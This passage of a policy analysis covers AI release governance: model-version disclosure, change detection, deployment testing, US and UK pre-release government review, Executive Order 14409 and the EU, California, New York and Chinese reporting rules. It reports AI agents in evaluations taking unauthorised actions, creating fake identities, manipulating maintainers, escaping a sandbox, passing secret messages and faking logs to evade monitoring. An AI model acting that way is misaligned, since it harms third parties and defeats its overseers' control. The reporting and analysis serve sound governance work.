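For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking". Businesses using OpenAI's API can choose a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't say whether OpenAI tested that version. Anthropic came closest to a full match. According to its card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions.

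Even a perfect label would not have earned the last point, because an outsider would still have to trust that the company was serving what the label described. That is a demanding standard, and the zero is not evidence that companies secretly swap their models. Companies could easily fix part of the problem by naming on the card the exact snapshot, system prompt and filter versions behind each result. On Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, each version already has an identifier calculated from its contents, so a tester can check later whether the model is still the same version.

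The study also scored seven hosting companies on four more criteria. Six met three of them, and Fireworks AI met two. The same model can behave differently depending on who hosts it. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't.

One person did all the scoring, so another rater might have reached different totals. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently. The scoring also relied on public documents and ordinary access, so a low score means a company disclosed little, not that it kept poor internal records. Meta's service was only partly open during the study.

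The totals also depend on how the questions are weighted. A long notice period before retiring a model can earn up to three points, while a way to match a model to its safety evaluation earns one. More than three companies might count as allowing benchmarking if their terms were read differently. Of the six that failed, only Cohere banned it explicitly, while the others had broader clauses about competing products. The finding that no company offered a way to match a model to its safety evaluation is the most reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples before settling on it.

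Outsiders can sometimes detect a change without the provider's help. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, using the probabilities that some services report for each word. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), they identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with open weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They had no independent record of what the providers had changed against which to check these findings.

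Many services don't report those probabilities. For these services, Chauvin and other colleagues developed a method that uses prompts whose answers can change greatly after even a tiny change to the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the method costs one-thirtieth as much as the alternatives. A customer could afford to run such a check continuously, but it would show only that something had changed, not whether the change mattered.

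### When a change should lead to disclosure or new tests

Regulators often require a developer to act after a "material" or "substantial" change but don't clearly define the term. Abraham and Bucknall instead propose three triggers, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full |
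| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools, computing budget or similar parts | Record and disclose it within a fixed period |

The component trigger is the most immediately useful because it needs no measurement. In the Claude Code case, it would have covered both the lower reasoning setting and the instruction to write less. Anthropic told users about the reasoning setting at the time. The bug would have been harder to catch, because Anthropic meant to clear the older reasoning only once, when a user returned to an idle session, and a log entry would have described that rather than the repeated deletion that followed. The drift trigger might have caught it, but only if the fixed prompts included a session left idle for an hour.

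Abraham and Bucknall do not set the numerical thresholds, which will be difficult to choose. A developer could also tune its system to the fixed prompts while its other behaviour drifted. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

It would be better to let developers make urgent repairs at once, with a short deadline for the tests, than to make them test first. Fable 5's new classifier probably changed the model's refusals enough to require a full evaluation under the capability trigger. If Anthropic had needed to finish that evaluation before using the classifier, either the weakness would have stayed unfixed or the model would have stayed offline longer.

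Full disclosure of a filter change could also help attackers by revealing exactly what the new filter detects. A public log can avoid most of this risk by giving only the date, version and general purpose of the change. Outside evaluators can receive the details privately.

### What a business can do for itself

A business that builds on a hosted model can't wait for better disclosure. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) recommends treating a new model version like any other software update that might break a product. The business writes down what the model must do, tests each kind of risk separately, and blocks the update if any result falls below the minimum set for it.

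For example, a business that uses an assistant to write code for its databases might require that more than 95% of that code pass the tests, that every structured file have the right format, and that no code contain a security violation. Separate limits matter because a new version can improve on average while getting worse at the one task a customer depends on.

A pinned snapshot makes this much easier. If the business asks for "the latest model", the provider chooses the day of the update, whereas with a dated snapshot the business can test the next version while customers continue to use the current one. If the new version fails, the business can rewrite its prompts, report the fault or look for another model.

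Pinning a snapshot may fix the model's weights, but the provider can still change a filter or another part of the service, and a business can't block that change. It should therefore repeat its tests on the pinned version, perhaps every night, and have a fallback ready. Pinning also works only until the provider retires the snapshot. Another host may keep it available for longer, as when Amazon planned to serve Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it. Nor does pinning control which models a company's suppliers use. As Forrester warned, any of its software vendors could start using Fable 5 overnight, so contracts should require vendors to disclose their models.

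The evidence for this approach is still limited. Chishti and colleagues tried it with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times by hand. Password and database tasks stayed fairly stable, while tasks that needed a strict data format often failed. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test the next. A silent update could have caused this, but so could chance, because language models often give different answers to the same prompt.

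### How large a change a test can detect

Suppose a business runs 500 test cases on each version and the old one fails 2% of them, or 10 cases. If the new version has the same true failure rate, the standard error of the difference between the two results is:

√(2 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 500) ≈ 0.0089, or 0.89 percentage points

About 95% of the time, chance alone will produce a difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.7 percentage points. The new version could therefore fail 18 cases instead of 10, a rise of 1.6 points, and the business couldn't tell whether it was really worse.

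A new version can also pass the test even if its failure rate has risen. If the true rate rose by 1.7 percentage points, to 3.7%, the test would detect the change only about half the time. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 2.7 points, which would more than double the failure rate. Distinguishing a rise of half a point from chance would take about 6,000 cases per version.

The margin of error is wider for harder tasks. If a model passes about half of its tests, a reviewer running 500 cases can't tell a change of less than about six percentage points from chance. A three-point drop, about the size of the one Anthropic found in Claude Code, could easily go unnoticed.

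Dividing the tests into categories creates the opposite problem, because each category is another chance for a false alarm. If each of ten independent categories would look worse by chance 2.5% of the time, the business would block about 22% of harmless updates. It could rerun a failed category with new cases before deciding. For security, where the business wants no failures, 500 tests without a failure would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

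A business can learn more from the same 500 cases by comparing the versions case by case. Suppose the new version fixes two of the old failures but fails ten cases that used to pass. Failures rise from 10 to 18, which could be chance when only the totals are compared. But if the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as ten to two would occur only about 4% of the time. The business would then have good reason to block the update and could send the ten cases to the provider. Before doing either, it should run those ten several more times, since some may have failed only because the model's answers vary.

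## Giving governments access before release

A business can test a hosted model only after the developer offers it for sale. Government testers in the United States and Britain often get it earlier, and they can run tests that customers and private evaluators cannot.

### What government testers can do

Governments' main advantage in reviewing models is their secret knowledge. If a model suggests how to get past a difficult step in making a weapon, a private biologist can judge whether the answer is plausible, but a government scientist may know from classified work whether it would succeed. Intelligence agencies also know of software flaws and attack methods that public benchmarks couldn't include without revealing them.

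The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, whose models it was to test in classified environments (Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026)). The White House was still urging Meta to submit its models in late June, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.

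Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and the institute publishes much of its work.

Neither body can generally demand a model before release. Developers give access voluntarily, so they largely decide which version the testers get and for how long. AISI had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the early American agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

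Government tests can also go wrong. In July 2026, AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key safeguards for hacking tests. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. They created fake identities on GitHub, where programmers share code, and tried to manipulate the people who maintain real projects. AISI traced the actions to a few connected behaviours and began building new network controls and live monitoring. A developer that hands over a model without its safeguards should ask how the testers will contain it, even when the testers work for a government.

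### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up two things.

One was a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security share the work. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The order gives NIST only a consulting role. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify because it could help with a biological weapon, although CAISI may still test it under its own agreements.

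The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore run up to the release to partners. Many accounts of the order describe them as running up to public release, which can be much later. For example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners on 7 April, before the order existed. Under the order's wording, the government could have started testing on 8 March, only 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using an early version and 93 days before the public got a model of the same class, Fable 5, on 9 June. When a developer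 releases a model to partners and the public on the same day, the government gets no more than 30 days before the public launch.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer five. The full period contains 20 to 22 business days, about the same as the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice gives as an example.

The order's section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer that refuses to take part does not violate the order. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss risks if major developers decline, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short.

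### How 90 days became 30

An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but "abruptly rejected" it after speaking with David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to a Politico report that LaCasse cites in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. The order he signed 12 days later was otherwise almost the same.

Politico's sources described three camps in the administration. Sacks wanted to put innovation first. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Defense Department, wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos because foreign adversaries might use them as weapons. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look, which is roughly what the order provides. The timing suggests Sacks helped shorten the review, though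 it is less clear who chose 30 days. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought the final order "gets the balance right".

The case for the shorter period was reasonable. Anthropic published system cards for four releases in the 84 days from 9 June to 1 September. If all four models had been covered by a 90-day review, they would all have been under review at the same time. The final model also may not exist 90 days before launch, so the government would have tested early checkpoints and then had to repeat its most important tests.

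The longer period would have been more useful for repairing software, which is one of the order's main purposes. After 45 days, open-source projects had patched only 6% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them. A month is enough time for the government to learn that a model can break into important systems, but probably not enough to fix most of them. The order partly addresses this by creating a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches, and by asking officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models.

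### The June export restrictions

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department restricted two models already on the market. It directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Its letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and took effect immediately. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

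The department used its power over exports. Under US export rules, giving a foreign national inside the country access to controlled technology can count as a "deemed export". *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described the department's action as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

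This was compatible with the order, which creates no licence requirement of its own but leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. The order's denial of a licensing power therefore gives developers little protection. For 18 days, exporting the models required a licence. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he wrote that "a license is no longer required" to export them, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

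Testing before launch had not prevented the dispute either. Anthropic said that it, the US government, AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The government then acted on the Amazon researchers' jailbreak, which Anthropic considered minor. In months of cooperation, the two sides had not settled how they would respond when somebody found a jailbreak.

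Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this action did not meet that standard. Its complaint seems justified, at least on procedure, since the letter did not specify the concern that Anthropic was supposed to fix.

When access returned, Anthropic published a commitment to give government partners earlier access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with its safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with the testers. It also committed to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government research. These commitments go further than the order in one useful respect, because they cover the safeguards as well as the model's ability to hack.

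Greenberg Traurig advised Fable 5's business users to find every tool that could call a restricted model, including indirectly through a supplier, and to work out which foreign nationals could use it. Otherwise, a company whose software automatically switches to the newest model could break the rules unintentionally.

### From GPT-5.6 to the August framework

The administration intervened earlier with the next powerful model. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 initially to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Altman told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, but OpenAI complied. It released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July.

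Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration since before the Anthropic dispute, and that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it had just seen Anthropic lose access to its own products.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August they presented it to a larger group of companies at the White House, but did not let them copy or photograph it. Outsiders know about the framework's contents mostly from unnamed people briefed on the meetings, whom Axios quoted in *Scoop* (2026).

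| Question | Executive order, 2 June | Framework, as reported in August |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold for hacking | Closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Does it cover open weights? | Not mentioned | No |
| When does the government get access? | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | During a 30-day period before release, with the model as close to launch-ready as possible |
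| Who is involved? | The NSA director makes the determination, after consulting others | Officials from several parts of the administration review the model |
| Who are the trusted partners? | The developer and the government choose them together | Not public |
| What happens after 30 days? | Not mentioned | Not public |

By reviewing a nearly finished model, the government can test the safeguards that users will face, but the company may have been using the model internally for weeks by then. The framework reportedly limits employees' access during the review and requires detailed logs of who uses the model. Nolan interprets this as restricting the company's own staff too. That would close part of the gap in oversight of internal deployment, but only during the 30-day review. It would also give a company that relies on a new model for its research a strong reason to submit it late or offer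 a shorter review.

The definition of a covered model is so vague that one source told Axios the government was basically telling companies "you know what I mean" (*Scoop*, September 2026). The same article reported that the framework had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before release, such as the Hugging Face breach.

The White House had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, critics were still asking the White House to publish criteria for trusted partners.

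It is therefore hard to tell which models have gone through the finished framework. The best-documented government reviews came before it. They covered the Anthropic models and GPT-5.6, and Google said in July that it had also given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The evidence for later models is less direct. A senior official told Politico in September that the United States reviews "every new frontier model that comes out" before companies share it with partners, and Anthropic has said that it is coordinating with the government on who can use Mythos 5.1. Neither statement confirms that a particular model completed a review under the August rules.

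### Who sets the standard, and how much should be secret

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order lets the NSA's director both set the threshold for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The order's wording is slightly ambiguous. Read literally, it has the director set only the threshold, based on a benchmark that three departments develop. But it names no one else to apply the threshold, so the Federation's reading is probably right in practice.

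The NSA also has its own interests. Defense One (2026) reported that it already uses versions of Mythos, while its parent department has been in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. An agency that wants the next model for its own work has a reason to ask for early access regardless of how dangerous the model is. This doesn't show that the NSA has misjudged a model, but outsiders couldn't find out if it had.

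The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and are financially independent of AI developers, but they depend on the Defense Department, so they would find it easier to correct a technical mistake than to resist pressure from the department. Their assessment would also take up part of a review that lasts at most 30 days. They could avoid most of that delay by checking the benchmark between releases.

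Governments have good reason to keep the benchmark secret. If the questions leaked, a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score would become meaningless. The questions might also reveal which weaknesses the government knows about. Companies will also share more about an unreleased product if they trust officials to keep the information confidential.

Those reasons do not justify keeping the rules of the process secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts the need for some secrecy but points out that export rules have long combined public thresholds with classified methods. A company selling encryption software could look up the key length that triggered a review without learning how the government would examine the product. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of hacking ability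 that lead to a review and keep the test questions secret.

De Mooy also wants a way to appeal and a fixed maximum review period, after which the developer can release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. That default seems the most important of these proposals, because without it a review that overruns can become an indefinite delay that nobody has formally ordered. The White House's public defence of withholding the framework was weak. An official told Axios that the fact that something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

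The administration has also reduced what the public learns from the tests. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That made AISI's published findings more valuable, but a few months later AISI's access was in doubt.

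### The dispute over British access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its public release that week.

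On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and gave as a reason that "they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

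The request fits the order's wording if AISI counts as a "trusted partner", because the government's 30 days come before any release to such partners. But in August, Axios could not establish whether foreign governments qualified (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

The American position has some logic, because every extra organisation that holds an unreleased hacking tool is another place it could be stolen from. But AISI is a security institute run by a close ally, and it had already found weaknesses in Fable 5's filters that a large public contest had missed. Delaying its tests also means finding faults that affect American users later.

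On 12 October, the British government announced that AISI would keep its access to models before release. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had reportedly lobbied for the change and said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

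AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched in November, so the promise has been kept for at least one important model. It is less clear how long AISI had the model and whether American testers went first. The successful test is encouraging, but it followed a political intervention and doesn't give Britain a right of access to the next model.

The order of testing matters most when time is short. If the US government takes its full 30 days and AISI then needs 20 working days, the two reviews take 58 calendar days, compared with 30 if they run at the same time. With a long partner stage, such as the 63 days between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, AISI could start second and still finish before the public launch. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 came out on the same day, leaving no such gap. AISI could then use Fable 5.1 like anyone else, but the model's filters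 still blocked requests to develop exploits, which is among the abilities a security institute most needs to test.

Before the first 30 days begin, a developer planning a launch should therefore ask both governments whether AISI can test alongside the Americans. If AISI can't, the developer will have to leave time between the partner release and the public one, or launch without AISI's findings.

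## Meeting legal duties to document and report

Developers can choose whether to give American and British testers early access to a model, but they also have legal duties with fixed deadlines. California and the European Union require certain documents by the day a model launches, and New York will too from 1 January 2027. In China, a company can't open a generative AI service to the public until officials have reviewed it.

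The table compares the four regimes in December 2026. The EU column combines the AI Act with the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply.

| | European Union | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since 15 August 2023 |
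| What it covers | General-purpose models, with heavier duties above 10^25 training operations | Models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies with revenue over $500 million | The same as California | Generative AI services open to the public |
| Needed before launch | Notice to the Commission, risk assessment, safeguards and a model report | Public safety framework and transparency report | The same, plus a disclosure statement about the company | Completed security assessment and registration |
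| Change that triggers a new duty | One that undermines the reasons for accepting the risk | A "substantial" one, by the developer's own criteria | The same as California | An "important" update |
| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 4 hours for larger cybersecurity incidents |
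| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services and Attorney General | A new financial services office and Attorney General | Provincial and national internet regulators |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |

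### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A more efficient developer could build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations than that, and the law would not cover it.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The duty to follow the framework is probably the strongest part of the law, because it lets the state enforce promises that used to be voluntary.

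Every developer of a covered model must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model. A smaller developer need only give contact details and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card that contains the required information meets this duty.

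Giving a model to any outside party counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A release to selected partners, like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, would therefore normally make the report due, even if the public doesn't get the model for months. Internal use does not make the report due, but a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing.

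A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident
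- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties, which apply only to large developers.

### New York

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of its wording from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Wiley.

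The main difference for a release team is the shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe one has. A company therefore can't delay the deadline by putting off its formal conclusion.

New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the developer's approach. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Developers also need the office's agreement to use any schedule for internal-use summaries other than every three months.

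A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement only identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contact people, and doesn't have to include anything about whether a model is safe. A company that fails to file one can be fined $1,000 a day.

### The European Union

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The "digital omnibus", a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, consisted mainly of delays to the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software and did not propose later dates for general-purpose models.

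The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will, which may be long before launch. The developer must then test the model, reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The EU requires these steps whatever the developer's own rules are, while California mostly requires a large developer to publish its own rules and follow them.

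A developer that signs the Code of Practice must finish its risk assessment and judge the risk acceptable before launch. It must also give the AI Office a model report by launch day, though it can take up to 15 more business days if it is acting in good faith and sends an interim report. While a model is among the developer's most capable, the developer generally has to update the report at least every six months.

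The Code's deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

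Progress reports follow at least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and a final report is due within 60 days after that.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission how it does so.

The AI Office can demand documents and test a model itself, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But a developer doesn't have to wait for a response to its report before launching, so officials may first read the report when millions of people are already using the model.

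### China's review before launch

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as most public chatbots could, needs a security assessment and registration. The provider tests its own service and applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Provincial officials can run their own tests before the national regulator reviews the application. An app that uses an already registered model usually goes through a simpler local procedure.

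Technical requirements from February 2024, which a national standard replaced in November 2025, listed 31 risks the provider had to test for, including subversion of state power, terrorism, discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers. The provider needed at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a random sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The service also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden ones, but no more than 5% of those on a list of harmless ones.

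The limit on unnecessary refusals is a good idea that the Western laws lack. But a service could pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update would probably have passed. The requirements also focused on what a model writes and barely covered whether it could hack or escape control.

The measures set no time limit for the review, and there is little public evidence of how long it takes. The Chinese internet company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public 168 days later, on 31 August. That gap is at best a rough guide to the length of a review, because Baidu was still developing the product and the measures took effect only 16 days before the opening. The regulator registered 238 services in 2024, bringing the total to 302, so it can process a fair number of applications.

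A long review of every new model would be hard to fit into current release schedules. China reduces this problem by reviewing services rather than individual models, so a provider does not necessarily have to start again with each new version. Under the 2024 requirements, providers had to repeat their own assessment after an "important" update, which left them some room to decide which updates were important.

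If a provider breaks the rules, officials can order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

### A launch, an update and an incident

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU Code launches a model in California and the EU on Thursday 1 October 2026. Training the model took more than 10^26 operations, so both sets of rules apply in full. Six weeks later, the company updates the model so it can work alone for longer. On Monday 23 November, the company learns that an agent running on the model escaped its user's control, broke into a hospital's computers and caused a patient's death.

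| Date | Day | Due in the EU | Due in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | −14 | Safety framework in place; notice to the Commission already sent | Safety framework already public |
| 1 October | 0 | Model report to the AI Office | Public transparency report |
| 12 November | 42 | New risk assessment and updated model report, if the update undermines the old reasons for accepting the risk | New transparency report, if the update is "substantial" under the company's framework |
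| 19 November | 49 | AI Office has the updated report | |
| 24 November | 54 | | Warning to a suitable authority, if more people are in imminent danger |
| 25 November | 55 | First report, if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure | |
| 28 November | 58 | First report on the cybersecurity breach | |
| 3 December | 63 | First report on the death | |
| 8 December | 68 | | Report to the Office of Emergency Services |
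| 26 December | 86 | Progress report, if the incident is unresolved | |
| 1 January 2027 | 92 | | Summary of internal-use risk, if the last one was on 1 October |

The company would probably send one European report by the earliest deadline and add to it later. If New York's law had been in force, the company would have had to report there by 26 November.

The update is the hardest part to plan. It makes the model more independent, which could well change the earlier judgement of risk, so the company must finish the European assessment before users get the new version. In California, the company has to check the criteria it wrote itself. A release team should therefore decide at the start of the work whether an update is substantial, while there is still time to test it.

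Incident reporting deadlines also depend on how quickly a company notices an incident. Anthropic took about seven months to identify one of its security incidents. Even New York's 72-hour reporting period would have started only once it had done so, unless staff had known enough earlier to suspect a critical incident.

### What happened after the Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of SB 53, and state officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report it. Mission Local reported that Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The public learned about the attack because the two companies chose to disclose it.

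KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law covers incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion applies only to deception in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. According to Mission Local, METR's investigation found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. That looks like an attempt to get around monitoring.

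One can therefore reasonably argue that the breach was reportable. But the deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law gives no way to measure this, so a company can honestly conclude that it has nothing to report.

Lawmakers created part of this gap on purpose. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and made assessments of internal-use risk confidential.

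The EU Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face attack better, because it doesn't require anyone to be injured. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the attack.

Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

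The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Attorney General Bonta wants a court order to stop the alleged practices, repayment of people's losses, and penalties of $2,500 per violation.

The suit alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes OpenAI's reply that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The company also said the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had found. No court has ruled on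 these allegations, but more than 80 losses of control would be a large number for a reporting law not to capture.

### Whether the reports contain enough

SB 53 requires summaries but sets no minimum for the testing behind them. A company could write that it followed its framework and found the risk acceptable, and a reader would learn almost nothing. The law does not prevent such vague statements, though it bans materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk unless they were made reasonably and in good faith.

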